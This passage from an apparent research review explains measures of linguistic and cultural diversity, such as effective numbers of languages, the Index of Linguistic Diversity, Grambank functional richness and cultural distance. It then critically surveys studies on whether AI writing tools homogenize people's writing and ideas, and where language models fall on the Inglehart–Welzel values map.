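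Essfors applied Leinster and Cobbold's method to the world's languages, using speaker numbers from Ethnologue and the Joshua Project, a missionary database. To measure similarity, Essfors compared lists of 40 basic words, such as those for body parts, written in a common phonetic code. For each pair of words, the method counts the fewest sounds one must add, remove or replace to turn one word into the other, and divides that number by the length of the longer word. For example, if we compare spelling instead of sounds for simplicity, Spanish *luna* becomes French *lune* with one change in four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The similarity of two languages is the average over the list.

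The results cover 4,565 languages and show how far a country's position depends on the measure.

| Country | Languages in the data | Plain effective number (q = 2) | Similarity-sensitive number (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 689 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| Nigeria | 346 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Cameroon | 218 | 18.4 | 6.1 |
| Vanuatu | 113 | 37.2 | 3.8 |

Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation, has the highest plain effective number of languages in the world because no single language dominates. Its similarity-sensitive number is a tenth as large because its languages are closely related and some of their speakers can partly understand one another. Brazil has 157 languages in the data but an effective number of only 1.02, since nearly everyone speaks Portuguese.

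The last column is more useful for comparing countries than for counting their truly distinct languages. In the median country, the average similarity between languages is 0.15. At that level, the formula cannot give more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, even for a country with a thousand languages. Part of the 0.15 is probably coincidence, because short words in unrelated languages sometimes share a sound.

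Accounting for speakers' shares changed the ranking of countries far more than accounting for similarity. Essfors concludes that a measure that ignores similarity is good enough for global comparisons, but not for places where neighbouring varieties differ only gradually. Madagascar, where most people speak some variety of Malagasy, dropped 71 places when similarity was included. The method also needs data that were missing for more than 2,000 languages and about 400 million speakers, so Essfors had to leave them out. A measure of similarity based on grammar might also give different results from one based on words.

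### The Index of Linguistic Diversity

All of these formulas describe a population at one moment. To measure a trend, Harmon and Loh collected repeated speaker counts for the same languages for their Index of Linguistic Diversity, which is calculated differently from Greenberg's index despite the similar name.

Harmon and Loh drew a random sample of 1,500 from the 7,299 languages in the 2005 edition of Ethnologue and searched nine editions, going back to 1951, for the number of first-language speakers. Later editions often repeated an old figure, so 11,253 searches produced only 2,703 separate data points. They dropped 391 languages that had fewer than two data points. For the rest, they filled the gaps between counts by assuming a constant rate of growth or decline.

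The calculation then has three steps:

1. Divide each language's number of speakers by the world's population to find its share in each year.
2. Divide each share by the previous year's share, and take the geometric mean of the results across all languages. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.)
3. Set the index at 1 in 1970 and multiply it by each year's mean in turn.

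With a geometric mean, a doubling in one language cancels out a halving in another. Every language has equal weight, so a drop from 50 speakers to 25 counts as much as a drop from 50 million to 25 million. In the imaginary district with four languages, the national language's share grows to 1.3 times its earlier level, and each local language's share shrinks to 0.3 times its earlier level. The fourth root of 1.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.43, so the index falls by 57%.

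The index fell by 20% worldwide between 1970 and 2005. This means that the typical language's share of the world's population fell by a fifth, not that a fifth of all languages disappeared or even that the typical language lost speakers. The population grew from about 3.7 billion to 6.5 billion, so a language could gain 40% more speakers and still lose a fifth of its share. Some of the decline may therefore reflect lower birth rates among speakers of small languages than among other people, rather than language shift, and the index cannot separate the two.

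Harmon and Loh also calculated regional figures for Indigenous languages, measuring each language's share of the region's population.

| Region | Index in 2005 (1970 = 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 0.36 | −64% |
| Pacific, including Australia | 0.70 | −30% |
| Africa | 0.83 | −17% |
| Europe and Asia | 1.07 | +7% |

The steepest losses were in regions that Europeans had colonized and settled. A low figure means that diversity has declined quickly since 1970, not that the level of diversity is low. Much of Europe's loss, for example, happened before the index begins.

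The quality of the data is the main weakness. Ethnologue's figures come from censuses, linguists, reference books and missionaries' field reports, with no common method. If one linguist counts half as many speakers as another did years earlier, the language may have lost half its speakers, or one of the linguists may have been wrong (Loh, 2017, *Indicators of the Status of and Trends in Global Biological, Linguistic and Biocultural Diversity*). To limit this problem, Harmon and Loh looked for languages with at least 1,000 speakers whose numbers appeared to double or halve within three years, and removed the figures they found implausible.

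Harmon and Loh argue that the remaining errors should cancel out, because they know of no reason why overcounts would be more common than undercounts. But errors cancel out in a trend only if counting habits stay the same. If early editions more often listed a whole ethnic group as speakers, and later ones listed only people who used the language, the index would fall without any language shift. The choice of source also affects the result. In Australia, Indigenous languages declined by 62% according to Ethnologue alone, but by 47% once they added census data.

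Harmon and Loh also report that the global decline sped up, from about 0.3% a year in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 1% a year afterwards. The acceleration is less certain than the overall decline, because the index rose in Africa, Asia and Europe during the earlier period, and they suspect that faulty data may explain those rises. If so, the early decline was faster than reported and the acceleration was smaller.

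The series begins in 1970 because earlier counts are too rare. It ends in 2005, the date of the latest Ethnologue edition then available, because the 2009 edition appeared too late to include. *Biocultural Diversity* (Loh and Harmon, 2014) adds the 2009 edition and extends the series to 2008. According to Loh, the updated version shows a fall of about 30% since 1970. A further fall of ten points in three years would be extraordinary, so improved data probably explain much of the difference. Both versions end well before the first chatbots based on large language models, so they can't show any effect of AI.

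### The range of grammars

Languages also differ in grammar, and a count of speakers doesn't capture what is lost when a grammatically unusual language disappears. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a database covering 195 grammatical features across 2,430 languages, such as whether the verb comes at the end of a sentence and whether nouns have genders.

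Skirgård and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology called *functional richness* to estimate what the world could lose. Each feature is a dimension and each language is a point, so languages with similar grammars lie close together. Functional richness is the volume of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. They calculated it for all languages and then again without the threatened ones.

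Worldwide, functional richness would fall only moderately if the threatened languages disappeared, because languages elsewhere have similar combinations of features. The regional losses would be much larger. In northeastern South America, northern Australia and the region from Alaska to Oregon, functional richness would fall to zero because every Indigenous language there is threatened. Oceania, the north coast of New Guinea and some other regions would lose nearly half, even though many of their languages are safe.

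These figures are a rather pessimistic projection, because the calculation treats every threatened language as lost, including those that some parents still pass on. But the method could understate the global loss. Many entries in the database are incomplete, so the team used only the 1,509 languages and 113 features with the best coverage. They then reduced the 113 features to two dimensions, which hold 33% of the variation, so differences in the other 67% do not affect the result.

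Functional richness also depends entirely on the languages at the edge. If four languages sit at the corners of a square and ten more at its centre, losing all ten central languages doesn't change the area they span, but losing one corner language halves it. A moderate global fall in functional richness therefore doesn't mean that the lost languages duplicated surviving ones. In the same data, two languages differ on average in 39 of the 113 features, and hardly any pair is identical.

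### Distances between communities

The measures so far describe variety within one population, whether that is a village or the whole world. To find out whether two communities are becoming more alike, researchers need to measure the distance between them.

For value surveys, one such measure is *cultural distance*, which adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. It starts with Greenberg's index, applied to answers instead of languages. For each survey question, researchers calculate the chance that two people give different answers, first within each population and then in both populations combined:

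Cultural distance = (combined − average within) / combined

They then average the results over all the questions. The distance is 0 if the two populations answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone within each population agrees but the two populations give different answers. If we treat the two villages' bread as survey answers, the distance falls from 1 before the road to (0.50 − 0.48)/0.50 = 0.04 afterwards. Skirgård and colleagues used a version of this distance to compare the grammars of different regions.

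Cultural distance is measured relative to the variation inside each population, so it can change even if the gap between populations doesn't. Suppose a survey asks whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn. In one pair of countries 70% and 30% say yes, and in another pair 40% and 0% do. The gap is 40 points in both pairs, but the cultural distance is 0.16 in the first and 0.25 in the second, where one country is unanimous. A rise in cultural distance can mean that populations have moved apart or that each has become more uniform. Researchers should report the variation within each population alongside the distance.

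For writing style, a common measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares how often two groups use each word or construction. If a word's share is p in one group's writing and r in the other's, and m is the average of the two, then the divergence is:

½ × the sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × the sum of r × log₂(r/m)

Both sums run over all the words in the comparison. The result is 0 if each word is equally common in both groups' writing and 1 if the groups have no words in common. If someone draws one word at random from the two groups' writing, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the word gives about which group wrote it.

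Suppose one group introduces a contrast with "but" 80% of the time and "however" 20% of the time, while a second group uses "but" 40% of the time and "however" 60%. The divergence is about 0.12. If an AI editor leads the first group to use each word half the time, and the second group doesn't change, the divergence falls to about 0.007. The first group's word choice has also become more varied, so diversity has risen within that group while falling between the two groups.

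For two groups of equal size, 2 raised to the power of the divergence gives the effective number of distinct groups. For the two villages, this number falls from 2 before the road to 1.02 afterwards, so they are almost a single community in terms of bread. *How to partition diversity* (2014) develops a more general way to split similarity-sensitive diversity into parts within and between communities.

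Differences in subject matter and small sample sizes can both make the divergence misleading on real texts. If one group writes about cricket and the other about baseball, their vocabularies will differ even if their styles do not, so researchers often compare only common words such as "but", "the" and "which". Even two halves of the same person's diary will show some divergence by chance, and the shorter the texts, the larger it will be. A study should therefore compare the divergence between groups with the divergence between random halves of one group.

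### What the numbers leave out

Most of these measures take the language as their smallest unit, so they miss changes in dialects. If every speaker of Bavarian switched to standard German, a catalogue that counts both as German would show no loss. Grambank includes some dialects, but Skirgård and colleagues kept only one for each language in their analysis. A similarity-sensitive index could include dialects as separate types if someone had counted their speakers and measured how similar the dialects are.

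Most of the figures also leave out second languages. Harmon and Loh assign each person one mother tongue, defined as the language that person would speak first if free to choose. Tanzania has an effective number of 18.4 languages in Essfors's data, but strangers there can usually talk to each other because nearly everyone also speaks Swahili. Loh points out that a fall in first-language speakers may not endanger a language that many people speak fluently as a second one. But bilingualism is often a stage in losing a language, as it has been for the Celtic languages of Britain and Ireland.

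Counts of speakers also do not show how much people use each language. Suppose everyone in a village is bilingual and writes 80% of their messages in the village language. Then they get an AI assistant that works better in the national language, and the share drops to 30%. A census would find the same number of speakers. The village language's EGIDS level would change only if people stopped using it in a whole setting or parents stopped passing it on.

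The formulas work just as well with shares of messages, words or hours as with shares of speakers, but the result would need careful interpretation. In this village, the effective number of languages at q = 2 would rise from 1.47 to 1.72, because a 30 to 70 split is more even than an 80 to 20 split. The formula does not distinguish a local language from one that millions of people use elsewhere, so an index for the village alone would show a gain in diversity even as the share of its own language fell.

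Finally, none of these measures captures meaning. Two neighbours who speak unrelated languages may read translations of the same article and form the same opinion. A Buddhist in Thailand and a Baptist in Texas may both tell a survey that religion is very important to them, and the cultural distance on that question will be zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is also zero, since both sentences use the same words equally often.

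## Does writing with AI make people's language and ideas more alike?

Most experiments on writing with AI compare texts using *embeddings*, because measures based on word counts, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, do not capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows. This *cosine similarity* is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and falls as they point further apart. It combines topic, ideas and phrasing in one number. Each embedding model also has its own scale, so a score of 0.8 can mean near-repetition on one model and very little on another.

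Two writers can become more alike in style while their ideas stay different. They can also take the same idea from a chatbot and each write about it in their own style. Both outcomes are more likely if chatbots give everyone similar answers.

### How similar the models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, based on what people had asked a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases. If this is typical,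 competition between AI companies does little to keep suggestions varied.

It is hard to judge how high a similarity of 0.8 is. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which makes them more alike whoever wrote them. The researchers describe the comparison in the current version of the paper as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

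Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the same data by taking pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all the pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but pairs overall still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

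Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The newer models' answers were about as repetitive as those of the older models, with an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. The two teams disagree mainly about the other metaphors. Jiang and colleagues saw a second cluster, in which time is a weaver, while Schaeffer and colleagues found many uncommon metaphors but no second cluster. Some models offered several metaphors at once, which made the answers look more varied. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86.

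People may also think of rivers first, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors from people online for a small pilot but did not use them, because they suspected that AI had written most of them. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports that Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people. They found that models' answers were significantly more alike than people's on every creative task they tried, although a typical model scored at least as well as the average person on most of them. A crowd that copied its answers from chatbots would therefore probably be less varied than one that made up its own, though most people do something in between.

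### What rewriting does to style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested what happens when AI edits text a person has already written. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of these come from its observations of real writing, and the rewriting experiments used far fewer.

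The team took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise each text under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase it or correct its grammar. They then scored each text's complexity using five measures, including the share of words that occur only once and the distance between grammatically linked words. Finally, they calculated the variance of the scores, which is lower when people write at more similar levels of complexity.

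The headline result, repeated in Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is that rewriting reduced this variance by 21–50%. But the main table covers twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, and the results vary more widely. Variance fell in eleven of them, in two cases by less than 20%, and rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Variance is also a squared quantity, so a fall of 21–50% means that a text's typical distance from the average shrinks by only 11–29%.

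Rewriting seems to have left the meaning largely intact, since 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. However, this evidence is weaker than it appears because the embedding model gives high scores to almost everything. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) used the same model to compare plots for different adventure stories and got an average of 0.83. Four members of Sourati's team also read 20 pairs of originals and rewrites and judged nearly all of them very similar in content.

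Sourati and colleagues tested how much a text's style still reveals about its writer after AI rewrites it. They trained computer programs to guess writers' traits from unedited texts, then ran the programs on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the gender of members of the US Congress, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where random guessing would score about 0.50. After rewriting, the programs also more often mistook writers for older people, men and, in Congress, Democrats.

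Some of that loss may come from the study's design. The programs were trained only on unedited texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might pick up cues that they missed. The paper also lists the link between extraversion and pronouns as an erased cue, but that correlation was already weak in the original texts (0.064) and changed little after rewriting (0.055), though it dropped below the threshold of statistical significance.

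The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and few people still write with them. The experiment also used every rewrite in full, but a real writer can reject changes or ask the AI to preserve their voice. The results are good evidence that these older models pulled varied styles towards a common level by default. It is still unclear how strongly current models do this and how much of the change writers accept.

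### Real writing since ChatGPT

In the observational part of the paper, Sourati and colleagues tracked the same variance month by month from January 2018 in 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 abstracts and 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch. In all three sources, variance began to fall or fell faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, and the monthly decline in their variance became almost three times as steep.

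To connect the trend to AI, the team used a detection program to estimate the share of texts AI had written each month. They then ran a Granger causality test, which checked whether this share and past variance together predicted later variance better than past variance alone. Including the share improved the prediction for the abstracts over five months and for Reddit over twenty months, but not for Patch.

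Despite its name, the test does not establish a cause, because anything that first increased AI use and later made writing more uniform would produce the same result. The Reddit finding is especially weak because the data end only 24 months after ChatGPT's release, leaving little time to observe a delay of up to 20 months. On Patch, variance dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, probably too early for many local reporters to have adopted it, so something else may have changed at the site. The figures also include texts written entirely by AI, so they do not show that people's own writing changed.

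Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, found no clear sign that vocabulary had become less varied. They compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, using three measures of vocabulary variety. Two changed no more than would be expected between random halves of the same year's articles. The third rose from 214 to 255, which indicates more variety. Words typical of AI writing, such as "delve", increased from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text, so AI had probably influenced the articles, either directly or through what journalists read.

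The two papers appear to conflict because Fitterer and colleagues measured variety within each article, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. If every journalist adopted the same rich vocabulary, each article would score well for variety even though all of them would sound alike. Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern after ChatGPT's release: the complexity measures rose on average, while the variance between texts fell. The news comparison is therefore good evidence that AI has not made the vocabulary of individual articles poorer, but weak evidence on whether articles have become more alike. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures suit the purpose and suggest tracking regional and unusual words instead.

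### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tests whether AI reduces the differences between two cultures. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans, recruited online, each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and could accept each one by pressing a key. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

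The team then compared essays on the same topic. The table gives the rise in similarity as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Essays compared | Rise in similarity over the same comparison without AI (d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians, all using AI | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans, all using AI | 0.33 |
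| Indians with Americans, all using AI | 0.44 |
| Indians using AI with Americans writing alone | 0.22 |
| Americans using AI with Indians writing alone | 0.12 |

With AI, writing became more alike both within each country and between the two. The last two rows compare each group's writing with AI to the other group's writing without it. Indians' writing came closer to Americans' than Americans' did to Indians'. This would happen if both groups moved towards the model's style and that style was closer to American writing.

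The evidence for the direction of the convergence is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ by more than chance. In their significance tests, they also treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays and one unusual writer affects every pair that includes their essay.

The second method does not use pairs. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate programs on the texts written with and without AI to tell Indian from American authors. Accuracy fell from 90.6% on essays without AI to 83.5% on essays with AI. For the emails, which seldom mention anything specific to a country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Because the AI-assisted texts had their own program, unfamiliar material cannot explain the drop, as it might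 in Sourati's study. Better grammar does not explain it either, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned earthen lamps, the worship of cows, and worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who wrote with AI, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would also fit Christmas. With AI, the vocabulary in the Indian participants' essays became more varied and reached the American level, so each text was richer by that measure even though a difference between the two groups disappeared.

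Changes in what people chose to write about were less clear. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with AI named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without it. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 44% with AI and 54% without. These groups are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's preferences, or even what they claimed to prefer.

With AI, the average time per text fell by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not significant. The paper's claim that Americans gained more refers to the gain per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%, and Indians also had to modify suggestions in slightly more of their texts. Indians relied more on AI for a similar overall time saving, with 53% of their final text coming from it, compared with 42% for Americans.

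### Shared ideas

In the best-known experiment on ideas, published by Doshi and Hauser in 2024, some participants received plot ideas from GPT-4 before writing a short story. As Wan and Kalman recount, readers found these stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Similarity was 10.7% higher among writers who could see one AI idea and 8.9% higher among those who could see five. In another experiment they describe, similarity between advertisements rose by 60% when AI drafted the text and by 32% when it reviewed a person's draft. The two experiments used different tasks and scales, so their percentages are not comparable.

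In a meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) put 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI on a common scale and combined them. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small but statistically significant average effect of d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-assisted works would be more alike than a random pair of unassisted works about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held when they varied the analysis, and they found no sign that unpublished null results explain it.

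The size of the effect varies by task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when a task restricted the kind of idea people could propose than when they could propose almost anything. They also report that the effect may extend beyond the laboratory, although field studies seldom assign AI to writers at random.

In PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the two researchers say that AI "can indeed lead people to think alike". The experiments mostly support a narrower claim about what people produce, because they compare finished stories, designs and lists of ideas. A person can submit a chatbot's idea without changing how they think.

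### Incentives, personas and human planners

Participants in a paid experiment have little reason to stand out and may accept the first usable suggestion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether this exaggerates how much AI makes writing more alike. In one trial 200 people wrote a short story, and in another 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT5-Mini as they liked. Independently of that, half could win a bonus for being more original than others, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

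Among people who wrote with AI, those who competed on originality produced more varied texts than the others, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. They kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text, and the technical quality of their writing was modestly lower. Their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote alone.

More than 80% of the participants with AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and the drafts closely resembled one another. Many of the stories opened with "I woke up". The final versions were much more varied, because people revised the drafts or asked for something more specific. But participants who were more familiar with AI tended to rely on it more, and their texts were more alike.

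Wan and Kalman changed the suggestions instead of the reward. They argued that Doshi and Hauser's participants converged because all the AI ideas came from one prompt. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 0.91. They then described ten fictional authors with different backgrounds and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots in the voice of each. Plots from different fictional authors had an average similarity of 0.83. People who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI.

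This is strong evidence that the loss in the original experiment was avoidable, but it also shows that someone has to supply the variety. Wan and Kalman prepared ten personas for one writing task, while most chatbot users start from the same default. Even ten personas may not be enough for millions of users, since plots written with the same persona still had an average similarity of 0.87.

Involving a person can also make AI-written stories more varied. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain in which different contributors planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Judges found the stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less varied. When one human planned the story and AI did the rest, including the writing, the stories were more varied than those from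 all-AI chains and just as creative. Having a human revise at the end also added variety, but made the stories less creative.

Simpler changes have mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking the model for an original metaphor, or telling it to write as a poet with startling imagery, made its answers more varied. With the best wordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool that first samples a model's usual answers and then steers the text away from them. It increased the variety of the model's outputs by 85–167%, but only 16 people tried it, and the figure doesn't measure what they did with those outputs.

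### Whether the effect outlasts the tool

Most of these experiments covered a single sitting. Jo and Raghavan's participants, for example, took an average of 12 minutes for the pitch and 25 for the story. A lasting change in people would matter more than a temporary change in their drafts. Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports that researchers worry about generative AI homogenizing cognition and culture in this lasting way. De Rooij and Biskjaer's additional analyses suggest that homogenization may persist after people stop working with AI. They state this finding more cautiously than their main result, and a lasting effect is much less certain than an immediate one.

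Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, make the broadest claim, that models narrow people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes it as an opinion paper, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in March 2026. Sourati et al. argue that models favour common patterns, users absorb them, and the resulting text then trains new models. Reasoning could narrow, for example, because developers often have models solve problems in explicit steps, which could discourage people from reasoning by intuition or association. People who never use AI could change too, because they tend to match the tone of the messages they receive.

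The paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data. Its evidence that AI is already changing how people write includes the same team's Reddit trend, which has the weaknesses described above. The claim about reasoning is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how people solve problems on their own before and after months of using AI, with a comparison group of similar people who had not used it.

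## Are values converging, and do AI systems push them together?

People who write in the same style can still disagree about divorce, God and how to raise a child. The World Values Survey is the best long-term record of such convictions, having asked national samples of adults many of the same questions since 1981. Almost all of its interviews so far predate ChatGPT, so they show how values were changing without chatbots.

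### Forty years of surveys

Modernization theory gives a reason to expect values to converge. In its best-known version, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that as economic development makes people more secure, they stop putting obedience and the group first and give more weight to personal freedom, tolerance and a say in government. If so, the values of poor countries should come to resemble those of rich ones as their incomes catch up.

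Surveys mostly show national values diverging. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Jackson and Medvedev, who found divergence overall. They used 40 questions and the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries surveyed more than once. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages, which rises as countries move apart. It rose for 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether obedience is important in a child.

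Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Values can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30, even though income per person roughly doubled in both places.

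Modernization theory may therefore be right about the direction of change in many countries and still wrong about convergence. Daryani and colleagues note that individualism has risen in nearly every society studied, though at very different speeds. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, also reports a common direction. A defender of the theory could reply that the gaps will close once the richest countries have little further to go. The surveys offer some support, because the spread between countries grew mainly in the earlier waves and then levelled off. However, Jackson and Medvedev found a clear link between national wealth and more distinctive values in Europe, but not in Asia or Africa.

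Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have become more alike. Suppose 40% and 60% of people accept divorce in two neighbouring countries, and 30% and 50% in a neighbouring pair on another continent. Decades later, the figures are 78% and 82% in the first pair and 28% and 32% in the second. The gap within each pair has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but the standard deviation across all four countries has grown from 11 points to 25. Jackson and Medvedev found a milder form of this pattern. The standardized effect of geographic closeness on the similarity of two countries' values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. The 0.16 is based on only 11 countries, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

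National averages hide changes inside countries. If a mountain community gave up its marriage customs for those of the capital, the country's average would barely move. Jackson and Medvedev warn that the samples may also leave out Indigenous people. They found no general trend in how much people within a country disagree with one another.

This makes an effect of AI harder to detect. If chatbots pulled countries together, the first sign might be slower divergence. A turn towards convergence would not be evidence of an AI effect, since the spread had already stopped growing. Individual countries also change course for their own reasons. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. Ten moved in a steady direction, four hardly moved, seven seemed to turn back, and the other nineteen were too unclear to classify.

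### Where the first chatbots fell on the map

Inglehart and Welzel summarized ten of the survey's questions in a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, deference to authority and national pride, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, autonomy and political participation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between countries' positions on the second axis and how democratic they are.

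Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (added in a later version of the paper). They told each model to answer the ten questions as "an average human being". The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression, but they differed more on the other axis, where GPT-4-turbo's were fairly traditional.

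The lean was partly a default that prompting could change. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, the average distance between its answers and the countries' real positions fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost perfectly without the instruction, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

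### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

Tao and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversations. Later tests give stronger reasons to doubt such answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Among people, scores on the statements and on their reversed versions correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as expected if people who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite. Among models, the correlation was positive, at 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with their opposites. Habits of answering, rather than the trait being measured, explained 81% to 90% of the variation between models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people's.

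Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how reliably the map measures language models. They gave its ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, varied the wording and tone of the instructions, and repeated the same prompt several times. In 49 of 117 cases, the variation in a model's answers was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study.

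This is a serious objection to ranking models or matching each one to a country, but a weaker objection to the claim that models share a lean. The ratio compares noise with differences *between* models, so twelve fairly consistent models would score badly if they all gave similar answers. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were on the self-expression side, including four Chinese ones. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the results reliably show a Western lean but not the models' exact coordinates.

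Models could still appear to share a value when they only share a habit of answering, such as picking high numbers on every scale. Tests that don't use questionnaires are therefore more informative.

### Advice and everyday requests

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a career that the user's parents oppose and a conflict with a manager. The models replied to users from ten countries, and two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with each country's answers to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale.

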